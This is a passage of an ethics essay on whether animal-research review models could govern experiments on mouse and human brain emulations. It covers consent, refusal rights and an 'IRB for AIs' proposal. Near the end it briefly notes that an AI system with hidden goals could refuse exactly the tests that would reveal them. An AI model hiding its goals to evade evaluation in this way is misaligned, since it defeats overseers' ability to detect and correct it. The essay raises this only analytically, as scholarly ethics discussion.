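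Such rulings are rare partly because Zurich is the only canton where committee members can appeal. Elsewhere only the applicant can, so the courts never hear complaints that a review was too lenient. EARA's *In Switzerland, laboratory animal welfare takes a step forward* (2026) reports that Swiss voters will decide on an initiative to ban all animal experiments no sooner than late 2027. In 2022, 79.1 per cent of them rejected a broader ban.

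### The necessity test for chimpanzees

American policy on chimpanzees changed through a test of necessity. NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether it still needed chimpanzees for research. The institute's committee reported in December 2011 that most of this research was unnecessary. It proposed that biomedical studies should use chimpanzees only if they met three conditions:

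- no other model would do, whether cells, other animals or human volunteers;
- researchers could not ethically do the study on humans;
- without chimpanzees, important advances against life-threatening or debilitating conditions would slow down significantly or stop.

The committee also wanted the animals to live in surroundings suited to their species. Behavioural studies had to offer insight that researchers couldn't get any other way, cause minimal pain, and use animals that accepted the procedure.

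Very little chimpanzee research met these principles. The committee accepted some work already under way on antibody drugs and split evenly over a preventive vaccine for hepatitis C. NIH adopted the principles at once. In 2013 it decided to retire most of its roughly 360 chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve. In 2015 the US government listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, and NIH gave up the reserve as well.

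This test is easier to apply than a harm-benefit analysis because reviewers ask what would happen to medicine without the experiment, rather than comparing a chimpanzee's suffering with a patient's recovery. The institute's committee also recognised that the chimpanzee's likeness to humans both made it useful and meant that using it required a stronger justification, a difficulty that a faithful emulation also raises.

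The test counted against chimpanzee research largely because good alternatives had appeared. If an important vaccine could only have been developed using chimpanzees, a study could have met all three conditions however much the animals suffered.

### Beauchamp and DeGrazia's upper limit

The American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia have proposed six principles to supplement the 3Rs. Three concern the benefit to society. An experiment must have no acceptable alternative, promise a net benefit, and be valuable enough to justify the harm. The other three protect the animals. Researchers must cause no unnecessary harm, meet the animals' basic needs as far as the science permits, and respect an upper limit to harm. The last principle, as Earl quotes it, forbids research in which animals are expected to "endure severe, long-lasting suffering".

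Earl finds two arguments for such a limit in the literature. One is that animals matter for their own sake, so only an immediate and substantial benefit could justify hurting them so badly. The other is that consistency requires a limit for animals too, since researchers may not normally inflict severe, lasting suffering on people, even with their consent, and suffering is no less bad in an animal. The second argument seems stronger, because animals, unlike people, cannot refuse.

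A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will object that any fixed limit must sometimes make things worse. In a case Savulescu describes, everyone on Earth catches a disease that kills five people in six. Doctors can save five people by taking antibodies from an unconscious person who would have recovered, but doing so kills that person. This policy raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, and Savulescu would choose it. If killing an innocent person can be right when enough lives depend on it, it is hard to see how hurting a mouse could always be wrong.

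Beauchamp and DeGrazia can reply that their limit allows exceptions in "rare, extraordinary cases" for research with critically important purposes. This concedes the objection in principle but keeps the limit for ordinary projects. A consequentialist could still ask why a benefit just short of critical should never justify exceeding the limit. The best answer is probably the practical one that a firm rule with rare exceptions may lead to fewer mistakes than a fresh calculation every time, given the biases that Savulescu himself warns about.

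Earl objects for a different reason, that researchers can compensate an animal for severe suffering afterwards. He imagines two marmosets. Paulo feels slight pain for several days and then dies painlessly. Ana suffers severely for several days, recovers, and lives ten very happy years in a sanctuary. The upper limit forbids only Ana's experiment, although most people would rather have her life. Earl concludes that causing severe suffering in an experiment is permissible if the animal gets adequate compensation.

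This would almost entirely remove the limit for emulations. A laboratory could shock a copy for two days and then give it two pleasant simulated years, which take about a week at 100 times normal speed. But Earl supports his view with the example of cosmetic surgery, where the patient chooses the pain and can't get the new face without it. Ana doesn't choose her pain, and the researchers could have sent her to the sanctuary without hurting her. Compensation is a good reason to treat animals well after an experiment, but the promise of it is a weak reason to allow the worst experiments.

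### A one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone

An exception for critically important research invites very large claims. Suppose the laboratory in the emulated-mouse study argues that learning how an edit changes a brain could help people keep control of advanced AI. It estimates a one-in-a-million chance that its study will prevent a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 8,000 lives saved on average.

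Almost any harm looks acceptable next to saving 8,000 lives. The full study involves 100 severe subject-days, so it would save 80 lives per severe subject-day. The version with 4 million copies involves a million severe subject-days, or 125 for each life saved. Many people would accept giving about 60 mice shocks for two days to save one person, so even this version would pass.

The result depends on a probability that nobody can check:

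| Claimed chance of preventing the catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Severe subject-days per life, with 4 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 125 |
| One in a billion | 8 | 125,000 |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 125 million |

No reviewer could tell these chances apart, and the applicant has a strong incentive to choose the first. The calculation also omits the risk that the study makes a catastrophe more likely. An edit that helps a brain learn faster might help someone build a dangerous AI. If that chance is also one in a million, the expected number of lives saved is zero, and the evidence for one figure is no better than the evidence for the other.

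With graded categories, a committee rules out some experiments before it weighs harm against benefit. It would therefore refuse the full study, however large the claimed benefit, whether it used the compound model or the cube.

The laboratory might get around the compound model by describing its outcome as "knowledge of how to control AI" and asking for a high benefit grade. The study would then move to the borderline cell, where the benefit decides whether it is approved. A careful committee would answer that the study can only show how fast copies of one mouse learn.

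Categories can also be too rigid. If an experiment really had a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would save 800 million lives in expectation, yet the cube would still rule it out because 50 emulated mice would suffer. That is very hard to defend. Ignoring the size of a benefit protects against exaggerated claims, but it also means disregarding the occasional benefit that really is that large.

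A demand for evidence deals with this better, because it distinguishes a one-in-ten chance from a one-in-a-million chance. Under the Swiss approach, the laboratory would have to support the probability it claims scientifically and count only what this study contributes. Nobody has seen how often such research prevents an AI catastrophe, so the laboratory has no record to draw on. In *Experimental Animals*, Kitcher (2015) argues similarly about ordinary basic research that people who defend experiments with a small chance of contributing to some later benefit should concede that they can't weigh the expected benefit against the suffering.

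However, a real but unprecedented danger would also lack a record, so the rule about single experiments could block every part of a worthwhile programme. Suppose 1,000 studies together had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the catastrophe. Each would be rejected because there would be no evidence for its own tiny share of that chance. Reviewers could assess the programme as a whole, provided they also counted all its harm, which would be 100,000 severe subject-days if each study matched this one. The ratio of lives saved to suffering would stay the same, but experts could examine the programme's plan and stop it if the early studies failed.

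If Article 55 applied to emulations, it would take the decision away from people close to the project. A government would have to send its evidence to the European Commission and every other member state, most of which would have no stake in the laboratory's success. The great-ape clause is a useful model because its medical ground requires an outbreak, which others can verify, and not just a speculative danger.

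But Article 55 might not apply to the emulated-mouse study. Two days of inescapable shocks may not count as long-lasting, and the laboratory could argue that the suffering can be relieved because the program can pause a copy at any moment. The limit also applies to each procedure separately, so if shocking one copy doesn't cross it, shocking half a million doesn't either. If the clause did apply, the state could still act before referring the case, and the run would be over in 29 minutes, well within the 30 days allowed for referral. The other governments might also share the fear of catastrophe and approve on weak evidence, or the state might withhold the evidence as a security secret.

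An experiment on emulations should require outside approval if it involves extreme suffering in one copy or a large enough total of severe subject-days. That approval would have to come before the first copy starts. A real emergency might not leave time for this, so reviewers would need a faster procedure for such cases, and they should expect applicants with weak claims to plead urgency too.

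## How well the review of animal experiments has worked

Limits and weighing methods help animals only if review committees apply them. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied how committees do this, mostly in the United States, Canada and Sweden. They have recorded meetings, read decisions, interviewed members and sent the same project to different committees.

If review works, different committees should usually reach the same verdict on the same project. They should consider the questions the rules require, and refuse bad projects or get them changed. Above all, animals should suffer less than they would have without review. Consistency alone would not show that review works, since committees that approved every project would also be consistent.

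Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, found 19 empirical studies of animal ethics review published up to 2012. Most dealt with who sits on committees and how committees decide. The few that looked at results counted approvals or asked whether researchers complied. Varga concluded that almost nothing was known about how well committees protect animals.

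### Whether committees reach the same verdict

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested the consistency of reviews with a random sample of 50 American committees. Each committee submitted three projects on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed, and another of the 50 reviewed them again. The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. When one disapproved of a project, the other usually approved it. Reviewers also found the description hard to understand, the design poor, or the case for the type and number of animals unconvincing in 61 per cent of the 150 projects.

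The unrelated decisions are limited evidence of how well review works, because the home committees rejected so few projects. Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, report that the committees in this study had approved 98 per cent of their own projects. At that rate, they had turned down only about three of the 150, which leaves very few refusals for an outside committee to confirm. Two committees that each approved 98 per cent of projects by lottery would agree on 96 per cent of them, even though their decisions would be unrelated.

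The design has other weaknesses. A home committee can question the researcher and probably knows the laboratory, whereas the outside committee presumably had only the documents. Committees also follow different procedures, so one may approve a project on condition that the researcher improves the pain relief, while another sends it back until the researcher has done so. All the projects concerned behaviour, so the result may not hold for drug tests or surgery.

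Individual members' ratings avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on rare refusals or on how a committee words its decision. The study's plan, recorded on Grantome, was for about 500 members to rate qualities such as scientific merit and clinical value. The ratings agreed strongly only about the animals' pain. Home committees also rated their own projects much more favourably than outsiders did, which may be favouritism or may reflect knowledge that the paperwork left out.

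An older study avoids this last difficulty because its projects were invented and belonged to no researcher. In 1989 the legal scholar R. Dresser reported how 32 American committees had reviewed four such projects. The committees generally agreed that the projects needed changes to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the use of animals was justified. The two studies had quite different designs, but both suggest that committees are more reliable at judging how to limit pain than at judging whether an experiment should happen at all.

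Varga cites the view that more uniform decisions may not be desirable, since committees exist partly because people disagree about such questions. That seems fair for borderline projects, but it is harder to defend a system in which one university's committee approves an experiment that another's rejects, and neither could explain the difference.

### What committees discuss

Silverman, Lidz and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Making and the IACUC*, recorded meetings at ten leading American research institutions in 2011. They transcribed the discussions of 87 projects, all likely to cause more than slight or momentary pain, and counted how often speakers mentioned each topic. If a speaker returned to a topic without being interrupted, they counted it only once.

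| Topic | Mentions in 87 discussions | Average per discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Pain or distress | 816 | 9.4 |
| Procedures | 770 | 8.9 |
| Death of the animals, including end-points | 543 | 6.2 |
| Reasons for the number of animals | 297 | 3.4 |
| Reasons for the species | 171 | 2.0 |
| Purpose or aims of the study | 83 | 1.0 |
| Importance or benefit of the research | 43 | 0.5 |
| Alternatives to using animals or to painful procedures | 29 | 0.3 |

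Members mentioned alternatives only 29 times, so the subject came up in at most 29 of the 87 discussions. Some of the projects were renewals or amendments, for which a committee may have settled the question earlier. But 51 were new applications, and members must have discussed at least 22 of those without mentioning alternatives. At one institution, nobody mentioned them in ten discussions.

Counting how often a topic is mentioned is a crude way to measure how much attention it got. Pain relief takes more discussion because it involves many details, such as the drug, the dose and how often staff check the animals. Everyone at the meetings could also see the written application, so a convincing account of the alternatives in it may need no discussion.

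There is some reason to doubt that members stayed silent because they were satisfied, though. *Tough decisions about protocol review* reports unpublished data from Silverman's research showing that when the member assigned to present a project raised a topic, other members were most likely to take it up if it was a difficult one, such as benefit, the choice of species or alternatives. The letter suggests that members may be reluctant to raise these topics first. If so, a chair could do a lot to get them discussed just by having the presenter go through each one.

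European law requires committees to weigh harms against benefits, which American law mostly does not. In *Reviewing the Review*, Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues (2021) analysed 18 documents from Sweden's regional committees, including both applications and decisions. Most of the decisions nevertheless contained no harm-benefit analysis, and none explained how the committee had evaluated the 3Rs. Many applications lacked information that the law requires, partly because the official form did not ask for everything the committees needed to know.

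Eighteen documents are a small sample, and a committee can discuss replacement without writing it down. But if the committee leaves its reasons out of the decision, nobody can check whether it did the analysis, and later committees have no precedent to follow.

*How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 empirical studies published from 2012 to 2022. Committees generally discussed harms more often and in more detail than benefits. They gave refinement the most attention and replacement the least. In one survey, members claimed to search thoroughly for alternatives, but transcripts, application forms and decisions showed that committees considered them only sporadically. Some members said they had instructions not to review a project's social value.

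These 12 studies provide less independent support than their number suggests, because they include the Swedish study, Silverman was first author of four, and two of those four use the same 87 transcripts. The review adds evidence on scientific quality from interviews with 45 current and former members of American boards that review animal or human research. Reviewers rarely checked whether a design was valid, and they looked less closely when they trusted the applicant's expertise. This fits with the Swiss applications, which authorities approved even though most described no basic safeguard against bias.

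Ordinary causes probably explain why committees neglect replacement. American committees must include a vet, who will know about painkillers and housing, but few members know much about methods that use no animals. Refinement is also easier to request, because a researcher can add a painkiller and keep the experiment, whereas replacing the animals means starting again with a method the researcher may never have used.

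Reviewers also have little time for each project. According to *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee*, the committee at Seoul National University reviews about 1,000 projects a year with 15 members and nine extra reviewers. That is about 42 projects each, even if only one person reads each application. Most of the other institutions surveyed had 200 to 300 new projects for about ten reviewers.

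### Who sits on the committees

Hansen and colleagues used freedom of information laws to get the membership lists of the animal experiment review committees at the 25 American institutions with the most NIH funding, and could analyse 21 of them. On average, 67 per cent of members were animal researchers, 15 per cent were vets, 10 per cent came from outside the institution, and 8 per cent were non-scientists from inside it. Of the committee chairs, 93 per cent were animal researchers. At least one of the three authors worked for PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, but the counts come from official records and are probably sound.

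On a committee like this, animal researchers can win any vote without other members' support. Members may also hesitate to criticise a colleague who will review their own project next month. Hansen and colleagues suspect that such pressures help explain the 98 per cent approval rate, but they did not test whether committees with fewer researchers refuse more projects.

Sweden's experience suggests that a more balanced membership doesn't guarantee that a committee will weigh harms against benefits. Each Swedish committee has six researchers or research technicians, six laypeople, and two lawyers, who serve as chair and vice-chair. Committees there also approved the great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000, and their successors made the decisions that lacked a harm-benefit analysis in the 2021 study.

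Adding lay members might not make a committee more protective of animals. In one Swedish study that Milford and colleagues describe, laypeople nominated by political parties empathised more with patients, while animal technicians empathised mainly with the animals. In another, researchers and members of animal welfare groups gave more weight to signs of suffering, relative to the number of animals used, than the political nominees did. *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* (Ormandy, Weary and colleagues, 2019) describes an international forum at which eleven experts wanted more community members on committees and review that is independent of the institution. Both changes could reduce conflicts of interest, but who the new members are and what the chair asks them to discuss may matter as much as how many there are.

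### Why a high approval rate proves little

Committees vote late in the process. According to *Everything about IACUC*, staff first check that an application is complete, and many committees also have a vet examine the procedures, drugs and end-points before the formal review. Under Montana State University's *Protocol Review Process*, the committee can return a project for changes before the meeting and again after discussing it. Researchers may withdraw a project at any stage, or never submit it because they expect trouble getting it approved.

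Published figures rarely separate these cases. Washington University's *IACUC Metrics* reports that the university processed 2,082 submissions in the 2026 fiscal year and approved 1,884 (90 per cent). The other 198 weren't necessarily refused, because researchers may have withdrawn some and still be revising others. The totals also include amendments to existing projects. Projects took 49 days to approve, but the figures don't show what changed in that time.

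Suppose a reviewer of the emulated-mouse study persuades the laboratory to drop the 50 copies that can't escape their shocks, and the committee then approves the other 350. This removes all 100 of the study's severe subject-days, but the statistics show one approval, just as they would if the committee had approved all 400 copies without reading the application.

A Swedish study came closer to measuring what review changes. Its researchers read the minutes of committee meetings from 1989 to 2000 and found that committees approved 18.1 per cent of applications only after modifications, most of which were refinements. Several of the modified applications were to renew projects that a committee had approved before, so committees were either raising their standards or noticing things they had previously missed.

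Some of the researchers Varga cites point out that nobody has established the right refusal rate. Hansen and colleagues cite more direct evidence from the United States. Federal audits, a survey of government inspectors and Department of Agriculture reports, dating from about 2000 to 2011, found that committees frequently approved projects that did not meet federal standards.

RAPS's *Animal Research Oversight in Need of Reform, Argues Researcher* summarises a 2012 article in which Hansen argues that American committees have confined themselves to technical advice, reworking the details of some projects and then approving almost all of them. The transcripts largely support this description. But it is a weaker criticism of American committees than of European ones, because American rules require little more than technical review in most cases. A European authority that only improved the details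 would be skipping a legally required step.

### Whether animals suffer less

In a 2012 American survey, 98 per cent of the committee members who responded thought that their committee advanced animal welfare, although vets often answered individual questions differently from other members. People who give their time to a committee are hardly neutral about its value, but unlike outsiders, they see how applications change.

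Defenders of review can also argue that it prevents harm before anyone files an application. A scientist who expects a vet to ask about painkillers will probably include them from the start, and one who expects a refusal may design a milder experiment. The committee then approves the project unchanged, so the improvement doesn't appear in any statistics. Oversight also continues after approval. WashU counted 3,250 inspections of facilities and laboratories in the 2026 fiscal year, when it had 707 approved projects.

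This defence is plausible and consistent with a high approval rate. But the effect could be large or small, and it is hard to separate from other influences. Scientists may also use better pain relief because of their training or a funder's conditions, or because an animal in pain can spoil the results.

Official statistics on severity don't establish how well review has worked either. The severe share of animal uses in the European Union and Norway fell between 2018 and 2023, which is encouraging, but the Directive required review throughout that period, so the figures don't compare review with its absence. The share may also have fallen because scientists changed what they study or because laboratories graded severity more leniently. In Switzerland, which also requires a harm-benefit analysis, uses in the highest severity grade rose in 2024.

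Varga suggests comparing the suffering that reviewers expected in each project with what the animals experienced. But the predicted grade of suffering reflects the worst likely effects, so many animals will suffer less than predicted even if the reviewers contributed nothing.

The comparison is more informative when animals suffer more than predicted. Then either the reviewers underestimated the harm, or the researchers departed from the approved plan. Varga stresses the need to distinguish these two causes, since a laboratory can fail to give the pain relief that a committee correctly required.

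Retrospective assessments under the Directive should bring such cases to light. They are clearly limited as evidence about review in general, and Varga foresaw some of the limits. They cover mainly primate and severe projects, rely on the researchers' own documents and often don't have to be made public. Even a perfect assessment would show only what happened in an approved project, not what the researchers would have done if nobody had reviewed their application. Pound and Nicol's study of six treatments can't show this either, because most of its experiments predate the legal requirement.

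A more direct measure would compare the application as the researchers first submitted it with the project as approved. Independent vets could grade the severity of both versions without knowing which was which, and count the animals in each. This would not count improvements researchers made before submitting, but it would show how much harm the reviewers removed.

### Reforms under debate

The Swiss parliament is considering a bill to amend the Animal Welfare Act. According to EARA, which represents the animal research sector, the bill would create specialised secretariats in the cantons as one of the bodies that review and approve applications. It would also make non-technical summaries compulsory and expand support for the 3Rs. A committee of the lower house drafted the first version, and the bill has to go back to that committee after a consultation.

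Research institutions fear slower approvals, more paperwork and the exposure of confidential or personal information. But EARA acknowledges that the responses from cantons, political parties and umbrella organisations show a strong desire for change.

A permanent secretariat could make decisions more consistent, because the same staff would see all of a canton's applications and could compare each with earlier ones. It would do less to reduce differences between cantons. Published summaries would let the public see which experiments go ahead. But if they followed the European model, they wouldn't have to include the authority's reasons, so readers couldn't tell how it had weighed harm against benefit.

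Switzerland will also require institutions to count the rodents they breed once the animals are nine days old, instead of 21. EARA expects the published totals to rise considerably when the 2026 figures appear in 2027, even if laboratories breed no more rodents than before.

If NIH's consultation on yearly animal numbers led to a rule, it would fill an obvious gap in the United States record. Critics want to change the review itself. Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Audit Published in Research Integrity and Peer Review Identifies Key Failings* (2025) announces an audit which found that researchers seldom search for alternatives, and search badly when they do. The organisation promotes alternatives to animal research, so it is not neutral, but its finding matches the transcripts. It wants a search for alternatives for every species, with specialists to judge the results.

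It also wants to stop designated reviewers from approving new projects, which would in effect send every new project to the full committee. A single member could then no longer approve a painful experiment. The change may not do much to replace animals with alternatives, though, because alternatives hardly came up in the full committee meetings that Silverman and colleagues recorded.

Milford and colleagues recommend checking a project's scientific validity before weighing harm and benefit. They also recommend moving ethical review to an earlier stage, because reviewers are reluctant to stop a project that already has funding. Committees would then spend time on projects that never get funded, but evidence from the United States suggests that the extra work might be modest. Funders there introduced a "just-in-time" option, which allows the committee to give its approval after the grant application.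 In a survey that Varga cites, 59 per cent of respondents said that this option had not reduced their workload.

### The comparison nobody has made

No one appears to have compared reviewed experiments with similar experiments that went ahead without review. In the European Union, most experiments on vertebrates would be illegal without review. In the United States, a private company that takes no Public Health Service money can experiment on mice without a committee's review, but it has no duty to publish how the mice fared. Such companies also do different research from universities, so a difference in suffering might not be due to review. Comparing the years before and after a new law has a similar problem, because drugs, methods and attitudes also change over that period.

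American committees may already review a project at a full meeting or through a designated reviewer, unless a member asks for the meeting. An institution could run a narrower test by randomly assigning similar projects to one or the other, then comparing the changes that reviewers required and how the animals fared. The results would show whether discussion by a whole committee protects animals better than a single reviewer does, but not how many experiments review deters scientists from proposing.

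## Consent, human emulations and proposals for review boards

Reviewing emulation experiments the way Europe reviews animal experiments depends on an argument from analogy:

1. Harm-benefit review is an acceptable safeguard for beings that can suffer and cannot consent.
2. Emulations are such beings.
3. So harm-benefit review would be an acceptable safeguard for emulations.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise is doubtful, partly because there is so little evidence that review reduces suffering, but better evidence would not be enough to establish it. A human baby can suffer and cannot consent, yet hardly anyone would let a committee approve an experiment that causes a baby severe pain because it might help other people. American rules on research with children allow little more than minimal risk when the child doesn't stand to benefit, unless the government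 gives special approval.

People who accept harm-benefit review for mice must therefore rely on more than the fact that mice can't consent. Presumably they also think mice matter less than humans. The first premise needs a third condition, that the subjects matter less than humans, and the second premise must then include the claim that emulations meet it.

### Emulated mice and emulated people

If an emulated mouse can suffer, which Comstock doubts, it probably meets all three conditions. It can't understand a description of the experiment, and its moral status is presumably no higher than a living mouse's. People who think living mice have a right not to be used will reject the review for emulated mice too, but for everyone else the analogy works fairly well.

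Harm-benefit analysis works badly for an emulated human, who could read a consent form, ask how much the experiment would hurt, and refuse. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If so, the third condition fails too, because a good emulation of a person would have that person's memories, plans and attachments.

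Harm-benefit analysis would also miss most of the ways an emulation could be wronged. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds a human emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and trains her until her goals suit human purposes. They list ten wrongs the company may commit: wrongfully creating her, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. Article 38 requires an authority to weigh suffering, pain and distress, so it directly covers only one of the ten. The others would count only if they distressed Emma, and a company that can edit her attitudes can prevent that distress.

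At some stages, though, Emma can't consent. Her first mental processes are incoherent, and for the equivalent of about a million years they resemble dreaming or psychosis. Prototypes of a human emulation should come under the rules for people who can't decide for themselves, even if the second premise might seem to fit Emma at these stages. A delirious patient can't consent either, and nobody concludes that doctors may experiment on the patient under the rules for animal experiments.

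### The study with a human emulation

Suppose the laboratory has an emulation of a woman called Ruth instead of a mouse. The rest of the study stays the same, including the 50 copies that can't escape their shocks and the deletion of all 400 copies at the end.

The current rules for human research would probably not stop an experiment on a human emulation. American regulations define a human subject as a living individual, much as the animal rules require a live animal. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* warns that the law might treat a human emulation as a non-entity with no protection. The discussion below therefore assumes that lawmakers have extended the human rules to emulations.

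In the United States those rules come from the *Belmont Report*, which a national commission published in 1979 after abuses of human subjects. It sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means doing as little harm and as much good as possible. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. An institutional review board (IRB), the counterpart of an animal care committee for research on humans, reviews each study.

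Like an animal committee, an IRB compares risks with benefits, but it also requires consent. A large benefit can justify asking Ruth's copies to accept shocks, but researchers still can't shock a copy that refuses.

Under the *Belmont Report*, valid consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. Each copy would have to know that it is a copy, that the laboratory has edited it, and that it faces shocks and then deletion. Spending an hour explaining this to each of 400 copies would take a researcher ten weeks of full-time work, for an experiment that lasts 29 minutes. The copies would have to run at normal speed during these conversations, or they would experience a wait of many minutes for each answer.

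The right to withdraw rules out the group of 50, because a subject who may leave at any time can escape the shocks. Making the shocks inescapable within the task but letting copies quit the study would not solve this, because a copy that stayed would be choosing to endure the shocks, and the laboratory would no longer be studying helplessness. For the other 350, the program itself would have to end the run as soon as a copy asked.

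An ordinary volunteer who withdraws from an experiment goes home, but an emulated copy of a person has nowhere to go except the laboratory's computer. If the laboratory deletes every copy that withdraws, the copies must choose between shocks and deletion. The *Belmont Report* says that prison conditions may pressure prisoners into volunteering, and a copy depends on the laboratory even more than a prisoner depends on the prison. Before asking for consent, the laboratory would need to guarantee a decent alternative, such as a pleasant simulated place to live.

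Deletion at the end of the study is harder to judge. Sandberg suggested in Live Science that an emulation destroyed and then restored from a backup suffers only a partial death, which seems less bad than an ordinary one. On this view, each deleted copy loses two days of memories, and Ruth's saved state continues to exist. Bradley and Saad would object that the copies are distinct persons and that nothing of them survives deletion. If nobody can settle this, the laboratory could at least save the 400 final states, though Bradley and Saad doubt that anyone could ensure such backups were never destroyed.

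The *Belmont Report*'s principle of justice warns against choosing subjects because they are easy to obtain, in a weak position or easy to manipulate. Emulated copies of people are all three, which is much of their appeal to researchers. The laboratory should have to explain why it can't use living volunteers, who already accept mild shocks in some psychology experiments. In this case, it has a good answer only if nobody could safely make the edit in a living brain.

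### Whether Ruth's consent binds her copies

Ruth could sign a form before her scan agreeing to everything, but she would be signing for herself only if the copy is still Ruth. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, argue that identity is largely a social construct and depends partly on whether other people keep treating the emulation as the same person. By that standard, a copy that spends its two days alone in a simulated box has a weak claim to be Ruth.

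Ruth's consent form can't bind a copy of her that refuses, so reviewers don't need to settle whether the copy is Ruth. If the copy is someone else, Ruth had no right to consent for her. If the copy is Ruth, she may change her mind, as she could have in her original body.

Ruth's consent form still matters, because the laboratory would wrong her by scanning her without permission. It might also guide researchers when a prototype is too confused to decide, as an advance directive guides doctors. But the *Belmont Report* holds that researchers should respect the objections of people who can't fully decide for themselves, unless the study offers a treatment they can't get elsewhere. So if a confused prototype tried to get away from the shocks, Ruth's signature wouldn't justify continuing the experiment.

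One copy can consent for others only if they are copied from her just after she agrees. Suppose the laboratory explains the study to one copy, she agrees, and the laboratory starts 400 copies from her saved state. Each remembers hearing the explanation and saying yes, so it seems fair to treat the consent as each copy's own. This would cut ten weeks of interviews to an hour. But the copies begin to differ as soon as they start running, and one that finds the study's shocks bearable can't speak for one that doesn't. Each copy therefore needs its own right to withdraw.

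Shared consent also creates a loophole. If a copy refuses, the laboratory can return her to her saved state and ask again. If small random differences lead one copy in 100 to agree, the laboratory would need 100 attempts on average, and could then start all 400 copies from the one that agreed. She would feel no pressure, because she wouldn't remember the earlier requests, but her agreement would result more from the laboratory's persistence than from Ruth's wishes. Reviewers could require a record of every request and limit how many the laboratory may make.

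### Consent from an edited mind

A laboratory that can edit a mind might edit it to consent. Bradley and Saad give four reasons why such consent wouldn't justify what Emma's makers do to her. She can't have consented to the process that produces her consent. She can't be well informed, because her makers have to deceive her to find out how she behaves when she thinks nobody is testing her. Engineering someone's agreement to a harm that mainly benefits others is also suspicious, so reviewers should want better evidence than usual, as doctors do before someone gives a kidney to a stranger. And her mind changes so much during training that her agreement at one stage is weak evidence that she would agree at the next.

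Ruth's case is easier in some ways, because the laboratory can tell her copies the truth and an unedited copy can decide whether to accept the edit. But an edit meant to improve learning might also make a copy less fearful or more obedient, and so more willing to stay. The laboratory could check for this by offering the same study to edited and unedited copies. If 30 of 100 unedited copies refused and only 2 of 100 edited copies did, the edited copies' agreement would be poor evidence of what Ruth would accept.

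Some philosophers think designed willingness can be good enough. Bradley and Saad describe an argument by Steve Petersen that it is permissible to create artificial people who want above all to serve us. They also discuss Schwitzgebel and Garza's imagined Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that joyfully dives into the Sun to collect data because its makers gave it that desire. Schwitzgebel and Garza think creating Sun Probe would be wrong if its mission were trivial, because it would then lack self-respect.

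Petersen's servants and Sun Probe have the desired values from the start, but Bradley and Saad point out that nobody could create Emma that way. Her makers have to change her values as they train her. This difference matters even more for Ruth, who had her own values before the laboratory scanned her. Editing out her objection to the shocks would be rather like drugging her before handing her the consent form.

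### A committee modelled on animal care

In an Aeon essay republished by Big Think as *Why A.I. robotics should have the same ethical protections as animals*, the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed that committees like those that review animal research should review AI research. They were thinking mainly of AI about as sophisticated as a mouse or a dog, which they expected to arrive before humanlike AI. Such a system might suffer without being able to report it, whereas a humanlike one could complain and start a discussion of its rights.

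Each committee would include AI designers, scientists who study consciousness, ethicists and interested members of the community. They would weigh the ethical risks of a new design against the benefits of the research. Basl and Schwitzgebel thought that such committees would probably approve all AI research being done at the time, because most mainstream theories implied that no existing system had experiences that mattered.

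The proposal applies the animal model to the kind of system it suits best. But the committees would have to decide which beings count, which the law decides for animal committees. Basl and Schwitzgebel distinguish "liberal" theories, on which a certain kind of well-organised information-processing is enough for consciousness, from "conservative" ones, which may require something very like a mammal's brain. A committee that accepted a liberal theory might treat a project as an animal experiment, while one that accepted a conservative theory would see only a computer program. American animal committees often disagree about whether to approve an experiment, but they agree that it involves an animal.

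A faithful emulation would reduce this disagreement, because it at least copies the structure of a mammal's brain. Legislators could reduce it further by listing the kinds of system that need review, as they do with animals.

Another slight worry is that the committees would start by approving everything. Members might get used to saying yes, and scientists might come to see the review as a formality. But a committee that first met after someone had built an emulated mouse would have no experience. Farahany and Seth's idea of review at thresholds fixed in advance would help, since the committee could save its attention for projects that might matter.

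### An "IRB for AIs"

A proposal on an internet forum starts instead from the rules for human subjects and suggests an "IRB for AIs" to guide experiments on AI systems, perhaps as a developer's voluntary policy. One reason is that the systems might have welfare. The other is that developers may someday want to make deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs, and a record of honest treatment would make their offers more believable.

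The proposal stops short of letting AI systems refuse any experiment they like. A system with hidden goals could refuse exactly the tests that would reveal them, and could give reasons that nobody can check. It considers four compromises, all of which run into trouble with a human emulation:

| Option | How it works | Problem for a human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal budget | The system may refuse a small share of experiments, such as 1% | Someone asked to take part in 100 painful studies could refuse only one |
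| Package deal | The system agrees to every experiment, or to none and probably never goes into use | For a copy made only for research, refusing may mean never running again |
| Refusal threshold | Researchers interview many copies, and all may leave if enough of them refuse | If too few refuse, those few may have to take part anyway |
| Refusal sampling | Researchers interview copies until enough agree, and use only those | The laboratory can get agreement by asking often enough |

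Only refusal sampling comes close to the rules for human subjects, because it never uses a copy that refused. The other three proposals limit the right to refuse, which human volunteers always have. Those limits are easier to defend for current chatbots, which may well feel nothing and whose refusals could do real harm to safety research.

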